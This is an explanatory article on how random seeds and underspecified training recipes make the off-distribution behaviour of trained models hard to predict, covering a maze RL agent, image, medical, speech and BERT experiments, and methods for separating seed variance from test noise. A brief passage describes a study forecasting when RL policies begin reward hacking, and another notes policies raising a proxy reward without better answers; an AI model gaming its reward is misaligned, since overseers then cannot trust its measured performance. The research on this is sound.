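# Underspecification and seed dependence in predicting the off-distribution behavior of RL-trained policies

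## Recipes, seeds and behavior outside the training conditions

In machine learning, a developer picks a neural network, a source of data and a procedure for adjusting the network's weights (the numbers that determine its output), and a computer runs the procedure until the network does the task well. Several steps use random numbers, usually including setting the initial weights and shuffling the examples, so running the same procedure twice with different random numbers produces two different networks. They may score about the same on the task they trained for and still behave differently on inputs unlike anything in training. This makes it hard to predict, from the procedure alone, how a trained network will respond to such inputs.

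The problem exists across machine learning. It takes a particular form in reinforcement learning (RL), where a network learns by trial and error and its actions determine which data it learns from next.

### The maze agent

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained a network to steer a mouse through randomly generated mazes to a yellow diagonal line. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) rebuilt the task with smaller mazes and cleaner colors. This cut one training run from 40 hours to about 40 minutes on a graphics processor (GPU), making many runs practical.

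RL splits such a task into an agent, which acts, and an environment, which responds. OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening of an online introduction to the field, describes the loop between them. At each step the agent receives an observation, here a 64-by-64-pixel picture of the maze, and takes an action, here a move up, down, left or right. The environment then changes and returns a numerical reward. In the maze, the reward is 10 when the mouse reaches the line and 0 otherwise. The attempt ends when the mouse reaches the line or after 500 steps.

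The policy is the rule by which the agent chooses actions from what it observes. In the maze it is a neural network that turns the picture into a probability for each move, and the program then draws a move from those probabilities. One sampled attempt at the task is a rollout. Write $\tau$ for a rollout, $s_t$ for the situation at step $t$, $a_t$ for the move and $\pi(a_t \mid s_t)$ for the probability that the policy gives to that move. The probability of the whole rollout is then

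$$P(\tau \mid \pi) = \rho_0(s_0)\prod_{t=0}^{T-1} P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)\,\pi(a_t \mid s_t),$$

where $\rho_0$ describes how the environment picks a starting maze and $P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$ how it responds to a move. Training aims to raise the expected return $J(\pi)$, the average over rollouts of the total reward. Langosco and colleagues discount later rewards by a factor of 0.999 per step, so a line reached at step 100 counts for about 9.05 instead of 10. Short paths pay slightly better than long ones.

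The last part of the loop is the update. The maze experiments use Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). PPO alternates between collecting experience with the current policy and using that experience to adjust the policy's weights. Roughly, moves that led to more reward than usual become more probable. Langosco and colleagues collect experience in stretches of 256 steps from many mazes at once, then go over it three times, each time in eight batches of 2,048 steps, making 24 small adjustments. The cycle repeats with the updated policy until training reaches 200 million steps.

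### Recipe, run and distribution

A recipe is everything the developer chooses before training: the network's architecture, the data or environments, the reward, the algorithm, its hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment) and the starting checkpoint (the saved weights from which training begins), if there is one. A run is one execution of a recipe and produces one trained policy.

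A condition is in-distribution when it comes from the same source as the training conditions, and off-distribution when it doesn't. A new condition can still be in-distribution, such as a maze that the mouse has never been in but that comes from the same generator and has a yellow line. Many RL benchmarks test only this kind of novelty. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives the example of training on a fixed set of 200 game levels and testing on the full range of levels. This tests whether the policy just memorized the 200 levels, but not how it behaves when the rules for making levels change.

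Ramanauskas and Şimşek, like Langosco and colleagues before them, replaced the yellow line with a yellow gem and a red line in their test mazes. Both objects were placed at random, and neither had appeared in any training maze.

Suppose one policy heads for whatever is yellow and another heads for whatever is shaped like a line. In every training maze the only yellow object is the only line, so the two policies make the same moves with the same probabilities. Every factor in the formula for $P(\tau \mid \pi)$ is therefore equal, so every rollout is equally likely under both policies and $J$ is the same. Another billion steps in the same mazes would not change this, because there is no rollout in which one policy earns a reward that the other misses. The policies behave differently only when the yellow gem and the red line appear together.

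There are more than two such rules. The network receives each picture as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Pure yellow is full red plus full green, so a policy could find the line using only the red grid or only the green grid.

| Rule | Training maze (yellow line) | Test maze (yellow gem, red line) |
|---|---|---|
| Go to the yellow thing | Line | Gem |
| Go to the line | Line | Red line |
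| Go to what is bright in the red grid | Line | Either |
| Go to what is bright in the green grid | Line | Gem |

Even if a policy always reaches the gem, a developer can't tell which rule it follows, because two of the four rules predict that choice. The developer would need another test, such as a green line against a yellow gem, to tell those two apart.

If the developer wanted an agent that goes to lines, a policy that navigates skillfully to the gem shows what Langosco and colleagues call goal misgeneralization. The policy remains competent under the new conditions but pursues something other than the intended objective. This differs from a policy that breaks down and wanders. The reward function was correct in the sense that it rewarded exactly what the developer wanted in every training maze.

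A training recipe is underspecified if it can produce many systems that score equally well in distribution but behave differently elsewhere. Its runs may still not split evenly between these behaviors, or split at all, because the reward is only one part of the recipe. For example, suppose that following color and following shape earn equal reward. Color is directly available in the pixels, while the network has to learn to compute shape, so an architecture or algorithm that picks up the easier feature first could push nearly every run toward color. Equal reward means that runs can differ, but only repeated training can show whether they do and by how much.

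### Policies that start from a trained model

The maze policy starts from random weights, but language models, the systems behind AI chatbots, already have most of their abilities when RL begins. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. Fine-tuning then trains the model further on something narrower, such as imitating good answers to questions. RL follows, and Lambert (2025) describes it in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the stages after pretraining. The prompt takes the place of the maze picture, the model's full answer counts as one action, and the prompt and answer together make a rollout.

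For most conversation, no program can check whether an answer is good, so developers collect human judgments on which of two answers is better and train a reward model to predict them. The reward model outputs a single score, which serves as the reward. This score is only a proxy for what people want, so a policy can learn to raise it without giving better answers. Where a program can check the result, as in mathematics or coding, developers often use that check as the reward instead.

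Starting from a pretrained model hides some of the variation due to chance. The starting checkpoint is part of the recipe, so every fine-tuning run begins with the same weights. But those weights depend on the random numbers used in one pretraining run, and their effects carry over to all the fine-tuning runs.

### What the seed controls

Computers generate "random" numbers by a fixed calculation that begins from a number called the seed. The same seed gives the same sequence. In a deep RL run the sequence typically decides:

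- the initial weights, if training starts from scratch;
- the order of the data, and which pieces of collected experience go into each batch;
- the training levels, in tasks like the maze that generate them;
- the actions drawn from the policy's probabilities during rollouts;
- any randomness in the environment's own responses.

The sources of randomness in training depend on the recipe. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, also list random alterations of the training examples, such as flipped images, and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. In the robot-arm experiments of *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026), the seed fixes the initial weights of policies trained from scratch, but only the sampling order and noise of policies that start from a pretrained model.

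The boundary between recipe and seed is partly a convention. The maze recipe specifies a maze generator, and the seed determines which mazes it produces. If a developer saved one list of mazes and used it for every run, the mazes would become part of the recipe. Each source of chance can also have its own seed. Nagarajan, Warnell and Stone (2018), in *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, did this for an Atari-playing agent, which let them, for example, vary the initial weights while keeping the exploratory moves the same.

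Training twice with every seed fixed can still produce different policies. Computers store numbers to limited precision and round after each operation, so the order of addition can change the result. Suppose a machine keeps four significant digits. Adding 0.4 to 1,000 gives 1,000 after rounding, and adding another 0.4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and the total rounds to 1,001. A GPU computes long sums in pieces, and the order it combines them in can change with the hardware, the software version or the number of inputs it processes together. Some GPU routines can give different results even between identical calls. Summers and Dinneen point out that no seed controls this last source of variation; a developer can only switch it off, which slows computation somewhat.

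Language models often answer identical requests differently because of batching, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains. A server processes many requests together, and a different batch size can change the order in which numbers are added, so the numbers behind one answer depend on which other requests arrived with it. The common explanation, that GPUs do many things at once, is incomplete according to Thinking Machines Lab's 2025 article *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, because the same matrix multiplication on the same GPU and the same data returns identical bits every time.

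The rounding differences are tiny, and most of them change nothing. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) notes that they matter when two candidate tokens are almost equally probable, because a rounding error can then change which one the model produces. Mixture-of-experts models are more exposed than some other architectures. In these models, a router sends each token to a few of many subnetworks, and *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (2025) describes how a rounding error can change which subnetworks it selects. In RL, a changed token changes the rollout and perhaps its reward, which in turn affects the next update.

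*When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (Feng, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) separates three ways that training runs of a language model can differ. A new seed changes the prompt order and the random draws. A new execution configuration keeps the seed and the data order and changes only low-level arithmetic, for example by splitting each batch into different pieces. The third method restores a half-finished run exactly as it was saved and changes only the rollouts after that point. People usually say "seed" to mean all of this chance together, including the part that no seed controls.

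Better engineering can make an implementation deterministic, which Nagarajan and colleagues define as always giving the same output for the same input under fixed hardware and software. Determinism makes a run repeatable, which is valuable for checking someone's result, but it doesn't show what the same recipe would have produced from another seed.

### Three things to forecast

Training with a recipe $R$ produces a policy $\pi_{R,s}$, where $s$ is the randomness in one run. Let $b(\pi)$ be a measurable behavior, such as the share of test mazes in which the mouse reaches the gem before it reaches the red line. "Predicting what the recipe will do" can mean three things.

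One is the score of a typical run: the mean or median of $J(\pi_{R,s})$ over seeds, or the same average for an off-distribution test. Another is the distribution of a behavior over runs,

$$p(\text{behavior} \mid \text{recipe}),$$

that is, how often $b(\pi_{R,s})$ takes each possible value when $s$ varies and $R$ stays fixed. The last is the behavior of one particular run, $b(\pi_{R,s})$ for the single policy that somebody intends to use.

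Suppose, as an invented example, that a hundred policies all score near the maximum in their training mazes, and that in the test mazes the mouse reaches the gem before the line 50% of the time on average. Every policy might go to the gem in about half of its mazes, or fifty policies might nearly always go to the gem and the other fifty to the line, and the average would be the same. In the first case, a developer knows quite well what the next policy will do. In the second, the developer can only guess whether the next policy will favor the gem or the line, even with perfect knowledge of the distribution.

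In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) study how to forecast the onset of reward hacking, in which a policy gets high reward by exploiting a flaw in how the reward is measured, without doing the intended task. They write a recipe as $R = (\pi_0, C, h)$: the initial policy, the curriculum (which prompts appear, in which order) and the hyperparameters. The quantity to predict is $t_{50}$, the first training step at which at least half of the rollouts hack. Because sampling makes repeated runs of one recipe differ, their target is the distribution $p(t_{50} \mid R)$. They grade forecasts of its median and its 20th percentile, the step by which one run in five has reached $t_{50}$. The 20th percentile matters to a developer who can do only one run, since that run may be one of those that hack early.

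It is hardest to predict how a particular run's policy will behave outside the training conditions before the run has been done. Knowing the seed doesn't help, because nobody can work out its effect without doing the training. Once the policy exists, a developer can test it directly, but only under conditions that somebody has thought of.

Developers often select the policy they use from several runs, so it isn't a random draw. Lambert recommends running several seeds on the best few settings and sees the variation among them as an opportunity, because a lucky run can become the final model. This selection changes the odds of behaviors that correlate with the score used to compare runs, but not of behaviors unrelated to it. If the developer compares runs only on mazes with a yellow line, the choice between gem and line is unrelated to the score.

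Generalizing from one trained policy to its recipe is just as risky. Its behavior is a single draw from $p(\text{behavior} \mid \text{recipe})$, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek warn that an explanation of that behavior might not hold after retraining with another seed.

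## Underspecification in supervised learning

In supervised learning, each training example pairs an input with its correct answer, such as a photograph with the name of the animal in it. Training adjusts a predictor until its answers match the correct ones. Unlike in RL, the predictor's mistakes don't affect which examples are available, so a developer can hold the data fixed and vary only the seed. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) did this for image classifiers, language models and several medical systems in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They also defined underspecification without referring to seeds.

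### The near-optimal set

Write $P$ for the training distribution, $f$ for a predictor and $\ell(f(x), y)$ for the loss, a number that is large when the answer $f(x)$ is far from the correct answer $y$. The risk of $f$ is its average loss on the training distribution:

$$\mathcal{R}_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[\ell(f(x), y)\big].$$

Developers estimate the risk on held-out examples, which are drawn from $P$ but not used to adjust the weights. Let $\mathcal{F}$ be the set of predictors that the architecture can represent. The near-optimal set $\mathcal{F}^* \subset \mathcal{F}$ contains the predictors that the recipe could return with equivalent, near-minimal risk. The recipe is underspecified when $\mathcal{F}^*$ has many members. This is a problem when the members have learned different rules, because equal risk under $P$ does not limit how much their predictions can differ under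 another distribution.

What counts as "equivalent" depends on a judgment about which differences in risk are too small to matter. The 2022 journal version also treats validation as part of the underspecified procedure, since picking the run with the best held-out score still relies on $P$.

Some off-distribution failures are structural rather than results of underspecification. In these cases, the training conditions favor the wrong rule, so every near-optimal predictor shares the defect. For example, most photographs of birds have natural backgrounds. Suppose that in some of the training photographs the bird is too small or blurred to make out. A predictor that also uses the background will get more of these right, so it has lower risk than one that uses only the bird's shape. Every run should then learn to rely on backgrounds and will do badly on a bird in a city street. Getting a predictor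 that ignores backgrounds would require different data or a different objective, and that predictor would be somewhat less accurate on the original test.

If the bird is instead clearly visible in every photograph, shape alone and background alone both give the right answer, so some runs may rely on shape and others on background. $\mathcal{F}^*$ contains a predictor with the desired behavior, and choosing it would not lower test accuracy, but nothing in the recipe favors it. This is an underspecified failure, and the maze with the yellow line has the same form.

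### An epidemic with two unknowns

D'Amour and colleagues illustrate the definition with a standard model of an epidemic, which has just two parameters. People start out susceptible, become infected, and then recover for good. Let $S$ and $I$ be the shares of the population that are susceptible and infected, $\beta$ the rate at which an infected person passes on the disease, and $D$ the average number of days for which someone stays infectious. Then

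$$\frac{dS}{dt} = -\beta S I, \qquad \frac{dI}{dt} = \beta S I - \frac{I}{D}.$$

Early on, nearly everyone is susceptible, so $S \approx 1$ and the second equation becomes $dI/dt \approx (\beta - 1/D)\,I$. Infections therefore grow exponentially at the rate $\beta - 1/D$, and early case counts determine little about the two parameters beyond that difference. If infections grow at a rate of 0.3 a day, doubling about every 2.3 days, then $\beta = 0.8$ with $D = 2$ and $\beta = 0.4$ with $D = 10$ both fit the data.

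What happens later depends on a different combination, $R_0 = \beta D$, the number of people whom one infected person infects at the start. Infections peak when $dI/dt = 0$, which is when $S = 1/R_0$. To get the height of the peak, divide the second equation by the first:

$$\frac{dI}{dS} = -1 + \frac{1}{R_0 S}.$$

Integrating from the start, where $S \approx 1$ and $I \approx 0$, gives $I = 1 - S + (\ln S)/R_0$. Putting in $S = 1/R_0$ gives

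$$I_{\text{peak}} = 1 - \frac{1 + \ln R_0}{R_0}.$$

Faris (2021), in *The SIR model of an epidemic*, derives the same formula, along with an equation for the share $z$ of people who ever catch the disease, $z = 1 - e^{-R_0 z}$. Three parameter pairs that all grow at 0.3 a day lead to very different epidemics:

| $D$ (days) | $\beta$ | $R_0$ | Infected at the peak | Ever infected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
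| 2 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 8% | 64% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 23% | 89% |
| 10 | 0.4 | 4.0 | 40% | 98% |

The curves eventually separate, but slowly. Once 1% of the population has caught the disease, growth has fallen to 0.292 a day for the first pair and 0.296 for the last. Errors in the case counts could easily hide a difference that small.

Suppose a computer fits the model by starting from a guess for $\beta$ and $D$ and adjusting both until the predictions match the early counts. As D'Amour and colleagues point out, the final pair depends on the starting guess. The starting guess corresponds to the random initial weights of a neural network. More counts from the same early period would hardly narrow down the pair, but a separate measurement of how long patients stay infectious would determine $D$, and with it $\beta$ and the height of the peak.

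### Random features

Neural networks have far more parameters than this, and nobody can write down the combinations that the data leave open. D'Amour and colleagues did manage a mathematical analysis of a simplified network called a random-feature model:

$$f(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{N} \tau_j\, \sigma(w_j \cdot x).$$

Here $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function. The seed determines the first-layer weights $w_j$, which then stay fixed, and training adjusts only the output weights $\tau_j$. For large models, two random draws of the $w_j$ give predictors with practically the same in-distribution error. But a small shift of the inputs, chosen to increase the first predictor's error, can roughly triple that error while barely affecting the second predictor.

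In a simplified linear case, the correct answer is a weighted sum of $d$ input coordinates, and a predictor has learned slightly wrong weights. Let the vector $e$ be the learned weights minus the correct ones, so the error on an input $x$ is $e \cdot x$. If the coordinates are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, the average squared error is $\|e\|^2$. This depends only on the length of $e$, so a second predictor with an error vector $e'$ of the same length has the same average squared error.

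Adding a fixed vector $\delta$ of length $\sqrt{2}$ that points along $e$ to every input raises the first predictor's average squared error by $(e \cdot \delta)^2 = 2\|e\|^2$, which triples it. If $e'$ points in an unrelated direction, it is almost perpendicular to $\delta$ when $d$ is large. For $d = 1000$, the second predictor's error typically rises by about 0.2%. The shift is hard to notice because its length is only about 1.4, while a typical input has length $\sqrt{1000} \approx 32$.

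The in-distribution test measures the size of a predictor's error but not its direction, which depends on the seed. However, this argument depends on someone choosing the shift with knowledge of the first predictor. Experiments are needed to determine whether the shifts that occur in ordinary use make runs diverge in the same way.

### Retraining as a test

D'Amour and colleagues use the same protocol throughout their experiments. They train several predictors with the same recipe, changing only the seed or some other choice that should make no difference, and check that the predictors score about the same on held-out data from the training distribution. They then apply stress tests, which are evaluations designed to reveal behavior that the held-out test does not constrain. A stress test may alter the inputs, compare accuracy between groups of people, or change one detail of an input to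 see whether the prediction changes. If the predictors differ much more on the stress test than on the held-out test, the recipe does not determine that behavior.

For image recognition, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, on ImageNet, a large set of labeled photographs. The copies averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary test images, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. On pixelated versions, the standard deviation was 2.4 points, about 22 times as large. If the accuracies follow a bell curve, the best and worst of 50 such runs would typically be about 11 points apart on pixelated images and about half a point apart on ordinary ones.

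Pixelation showed the differences between runs unusually clearly. On several of the other image tests, the standard deviation across runs was below one point, so choosing the better of two runs would gain little. All the runs also lose accuracy on corrupted images. Where that shared loss is larger than the gap between runs, a developer can predict most of the lost accuracy from the training recipe without knowing the seed.

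D'Amour and colleagues also tested BiT, a larger image classifier pretrained on more data (300 million images). They fine-tuned it 30 times, and the runs again differed more on corrupted images than on ordinary ones, even though they all started from the same pretrained weights.

The medical cases involve shifts that a hospital could plausibly encounter. Several runs of one training recipe produced predictors that detect diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. The stress test used photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data. *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* (D'Amour and Heller, 2021) reports that the runs varied more on the new camera than their ordinary test scores suggested. A clinic that had tested one run on its new camera would therefore have to test again after retraining, even with the same recipe.

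Another recipe produced predictors that recognize skin conditions, and the stress test compared their accuracy across skin types. Overall accuracy was stable from run to run, but accuracy for some skin types varied more. This evidence is weaker because a skin type with few patients gives a noisy estimate of accuracy, so some variation would appear even between equally good runs. D'Amour and colleagues checked for this with permutation tests, which shuffle results between the runs to estimate how much variation chance alone would produce. They found that some of the dermatology results were consistent with sampling noise. Researchers also disagree about whether most reported differences between runs are noise of this kind.

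A polygenic risk score predicts a trait by adding up the small effects of many genetic variants. People tend to inherit nearby variants together, so several of them carry almost the same information, and whoever builds the score has to pick one to represent the group. This arbitrary pick plays the role of the seed. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 scores that differed in these picks and ranked them by how well they predicted the trait. The ranking in the training population was only weakly related to the ranking in another population, with a rank correlation of 0.135, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Nearby variants are interchangeable only as long as people inherit them together, and the patterns of inheritance differ between populations.

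A similar ambiguity arises with patient records. A model can predict acute kidney injury from physiological signals, such as blood test results, or operational ones, such as when staff ordered the tests. Both kinds improve predictions at the hospital that supplied the data. The model's reliance on each kind varied between training runs, and a model that depends on one hospital's routine may fail when the routine changes.

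The language experiment is the most informative about pretrained models because it varied the seed in both pretraining and fine-tuning. BERT is a language model from 2018 that developers usually fine-tune for a particular task. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained it five times and fine-tuned each of the five checkpoints 20 times for each task. They then tested whether the models used gender as a shortcut, for example by connecting a pronoun to an occupation because most people in that occupation are of the pronoun's gender. Some models relied on such correlations more than others, although the recipe was the same. With 20 fine-tunings per checkpoint, researchers can check whether models from the same checkpoint resemble each other more than models from different checkpoints. The 30 BiT runs didn't allow this comparison because they shared a single checkpoint.

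These systems all learned from fixed datasets, and none is an RL policy, so the measured spreads may not hold for agents like the maze mouse.

### Older ideas about equally good models

Statisticians knew long before this that several models can fit the same data equally well. In 2001 Leo Breiman called it the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, give the modern definition. The Rashomon set contains every model in a class whose loss is within a tolerance $\epsilon$ of the best:

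$$\mathcal{R}_\epsilon = \{ f \in \mathcal{F} : L(f) \le L^* + \epsilon \}.$$

This is close to $\mathcal{F}^*$ with the tolerance written out. For some simple models, such as small decision trees, software can list the whole set, according to *Allocation Multiplicity* (2025). For neural networks, researchers can only sample it, for example by training with new seeds.

Predictive multiplicity means that models in the set give different answers to the same input. Two measures of it are ambiguity, the share of test inputs on which at least two of the models disagree, and discrepancy, the largest number of answers that could change if a developer replaced one model with another from the set. Because of predictive multiplicity, a person's loan or diagnosis can depend on which of two equally accurate models an institution happens to use. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) found that 35% of the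 papers it reviewed dealt with predictive multiplicity, and it argues that the term should also cover differences in fairness or in the explanations that models support.

Most of this work concerns inputs from the training distribution, where accuracy limits disagreement. If two classifiers are each right 95% of the time, they can disagree on at most 10% of inputs, because at least one must be wrong wherever they differ. Training accuracy doesn't limit disagreement off-distribution, so two maze policies can have zero predictive multiplicity in training and still head for different objects in the test mazes.

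The number of near-optimal models is also a poor guide to how much they differ. Apicella and colleagues trained pools of 100 networks, varying only the initial weights, only the order of the data, only the dropout, or all three. On their three tabular datasets, varying the initial weights usually produced the widest range of accuracy, so fewer networks were close enough in accuracy to the best one to count as near-optimal. But the networks in these smaller sets often differed more in their predictions on individual inputs than those in the larger sets produced by reordering the data.

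Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, tried to extend the idea to off-distribution behavior. They define the degree of underspecification as the share of $\mathcal{F}$, by volume, taken up by the largest group of models that all have low training and validation risk, but any two of which give different answers to nearly every off-distribution input. Taken literally, the definition doesn't work for the yes-or-no tasks they state it for. At least two of any three models must give the same answer to a given input, so three models can't all disagree with one another on nearly every input.

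As a workable substitute, their experiments train several models at once and penalize them for being sensitive to the same changes in the input, which pushes each model toward different features. A second penalty encourages the models to use features that vary in natural images instead of meaningless combinations of pixels. The number of models that can satisfy both constraints while scoring well gives an idea of how much the data leave undetermined. Some of the resulting models used features that ordinarily trained models did not use, and they did better off-distribution.

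Structural and underspecified failures can be hard to tell apart because, as Teney and colleagues note, different initial weights don't always lead to significantly different models. If fifty ordinary runs share a defect, the cause may be structural, or the near-optimal set may contain better predictors that the training recipe almost never reaches. The next run will probably have the defect in either case, so forecasting what the recipe will do doesn't require knowing which explanation is right. The distinction matters to someone trying to fix the defect, because a fix doesn't have to reduce in-distribution accuracy if the near-optimal set contains better predictors.

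### A current speech model

Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, repeated the seed experiment on Granite-Speech-2B, a speech recognizer built around a language model. One network encodes the audio, a projector compresses it into tokens, and the language model writes the transcript. Ginjala and colleagues fine-tuned the projector and a small set of added weights in the language model on 460 hours of clear audiobook recordings. They used six seeds and measured word error rate, roughly the number of mistakes per hundred words.

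The six runs differed by at most 0.04 points on held-out audiobook recordings, but by as much as 8.57 points on Common Voice, a collection of recordings by volunteers. The run with the lowest error on the audiobooks had the highest error on Common Voice, so choosing a run by its in-distribution score would have selected the worst one for the new speakers. With a language model four times as large (8 billion parameters), the spread over three seeds was still much larger on Common Voice (2.66 points) than on audiobooks (0.06 points).

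All six runs began from the same released weights, so the seed controlled only dropout and the order of the data. Turning off dropout left most of the variation in place. Data order is probably the main cause, though Ginjala and colleagues did not force the GPUs to compute deterministically, so rounding differences may have contributed.

They also compared the effect of the seed with that of a deliberate change to the recipe, in how strongly the projector compresses the audio. They trained one model for each combination of three compression settings and three seeds, then measured the gap in error rate between the best- and worst-served groups of speakers, relative to the overall rate. For ethnic groups, the seed accounted for 85.3% of the variation in this gap and compression for 8.3%. For age groups, the seed accounted for 4.9% and compression for 90.8%. The same recipe can thus largely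 determine one behavior and leave another mostly to chance, and one can't tell which from the ordinary test score.

More varied training data reduced the effect. With 960 hours of recordings, including harder ones, changing the seed produced more variation than compression in 6 of 30 comparisons, down from 23 at 460 hours. The amount of data alone doesn't explain the improvement, since going from 100 to 460 hours of clear recordings had made the runs differ more. Training for three passes through the data instead of one also didn't make the runs more similar.

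Ginjala and colleagues checked whether these differences came from measurement error. They enlarged their accent test from 2,333 recordings to 8,998, which made the uncertainty in the measured gap for a single run nine times smaller. The standard deviation between seeds fell only from 1.273 to 1.219. If the runs had differed only because the test was too small, the standard deviation should have fallen much more.

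The usual error bars don't include this variation. For Black speakers, the group with the highest error rate, the six runs covered a range of 4.68 points, while the 95% interval computed from one run was 1.76 points wide. That interval describes how the score might change with a different sample of recordings, but not with a different seed. The same problem affects claims in medical imaging that one model beats another. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) adds a term for seed variance to the statistical comparison and uses simulations to estimate how much stronger the evidence for such a claim must be.

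## Separating real differences between runs from measurement noise

Ginjala and colleagues collected a larger test set to check that their runs really differed. A developer can often check this with the existing test set by comparing which examples each run gets wrong.

Suppose a test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions. Every run of a recipe answers 800 of them correctly and has an independent 50% chance of getting each of the other 200 right. All runs then have the same true error rate, 10%, over an unlimited supply of similar questions. On this test, a run makes 100 errors on average, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{200 \times 0.25} \approx 7.1$. The measured error rates therefore have a standard deviation of 0.71 percentage points, even though the seed has no effect on how good a run is.

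### Splitting the variance

Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, gives the general formula. Let $h$ be the network that a random seed produces, $\text{err}(h)$ its true error rate and $\text{err}_S(h)$ its error rate on a test set $S$ of $n$ examples. Let $\text{err}_{x,y}(h)$ be 1 if the network gets the example $(x,y)$ wrong and 0 otherwise. Then, on average over possible test sets,

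$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S\big[\text{Var}_h(\text{err}_S(h))\big]}_{\text{observed variance}} = \Big(1-\frac{1}{n}\Big)\underbrace{\text{Var}_h(\text{err}(h))}_{\text{seed variance}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\,\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\big[\text{Var}_h(\text{err}_{x,y}(h))\big]}_{\text{test-sampling noise}}.$$

The noise term comes from runs getting individual examples right or wrong by chance, and it shrinks as the test grows. The seed variance does not depend on test size. It is positive only if some runs really are worse than others, so that a run that misses one example is more likely to miss others.

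Rearranging the formula gives an estimate of the seed variance from one test set:

$$\hat\sigma^2 = \frac{n}{n-1}\Big(\text{Var}_h(\text{err}_S(h)) - \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\text{Var}_h(\text{err}_{x_i,y_i}(h))\Big).$$

In the example, the noise variance is $0.71^2 \approx 0.5$. If the measured error rates of many runs had a standard deviation of 1.2 points, the observed variance would be 1.44. Subtracting 0.5 leaves 0.94, so the true error rates would have a standard deviation of about 0.97 points. If the observed standard deviation were 0.71, the same subtraction would leave no variance to attribute to real differences between runs.

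The measurement noise in a comparison between runs differs from the usual margin of error on a test score. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) gives a margin of ±3.4 points for a 1,000-item benchmark, which reflects chance in which items were included. An unusually hard set of items lowers every run's score, so part of that error cancels when a developer compares runs on the same items.

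### Do lucky seeds stay lucky?

Jordan trained a small image classifier 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a standard set of photographs in ten classes, changing only the seed. Accuracy on the 10,000 test images averaged 94.42%, and the best and worst runs were 1.4 points apart. To see whether the best runs were really better, Jordan split the test images in half. The quarter of runs that did best on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other, so retraining until a good score turned up would have gained almost nothing.

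Errors on different images were almost independent, as in the coin-flip example. For instance, 36.2% of the runs classified one image correctly and 60.7% did so for another. If the errors were fully independent, 21.97% of the runs would get both right, and 21.83% did.

The estimator shows how much of the spread was real in several experiments:

| Training and test | Observed standard deviation (points) | After removing noise (points) |
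|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 4 passes through the data | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| CIFAR-10, 64 passes | 0.149 | 0.033 |
| ImageNet | 0.118 | 0.034 |
| BERT-base, fine-tuned | 0.80 | 0.21 |
| BERT-large, fine-tuned | 2.24 | 2.08 |

On CIFAR-10, runs that stopped early had real differences in quality, but most of that difference disappeared with longer training. After 64 passes through the training data, about 95% of the observed variance was noise.

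Jordan fine-tuned BERT-base and BERT-large 1,000 times each on a task with 1,725 test examples. Only BERT-large had much real variation between runs, with about 100 times the variance of BERT-base, although the observed standard deviations suggest that both are unstable. Choosing among BERT-base runs by validation score was nearly useless, because the top 15% beat the average by only 0.09 points on the test set. For BERT-large, running several seeds and keeping the best one does help.

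Jordan also found a way to predict the noise without repeated training when there are only two possible answers. Suppose that among questions to which a share $q$ of runs answers yes, yes is correct for a fraction $q$. A random run is then wrong with probability $2q(1-q)$, and the variance of its error on each question is $q(1-q)$. The noise variance is therefore about $\text{err}/2n$, where $\text{err}$ is the error rate and $n$ is the number of examples. For a 10% error rate and 1,000 questions, this again gives a standard deviation of 0.71 points. Across 511 two-class versions of CIFAR-10, the formula predicted the observed variation with $R^2 = 0.996$. It predicts the total variance only where seed variance is negligible, so it is a poor guide off-distribution.

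### Real differences under distribution shift

Jordan's conclusion that seeds hardly matter applies when training is stable and the test data come from the training distribution. Jordan also tested the 1,000 ImageNet runs on other image collections. With measurement noise removed, the standard deviation between runs was 0.071 points on a collection meant to reproduce the original distribution, about 0.18 points on each of two shifted collections, and 0.257 points on a third, made up of sketches. The variance on sketches was about 57 times that on ordinary ImageNet images. Jordan could not explain why real variance appears together with distribution shift.

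A seed that does well under one shift may not do well under another. Across seeds, accuracy on the sketches explained only 14% of the variance in accuracy on another collection that also contains many drawings. For nearly every other pair of collections, accuracy on one explained less than 1% of the variance in accuracy on the other.

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour and colleagues also applied permutation tests to their 50 ImageNet classifiers. Chance could easily explain the spread in accuracy on ordinary images ($p = 0.203$) but not on ObjectNet, a collection of objects in unusual settings ($p = 0.002$). Jordan's estimates show the same pattern.

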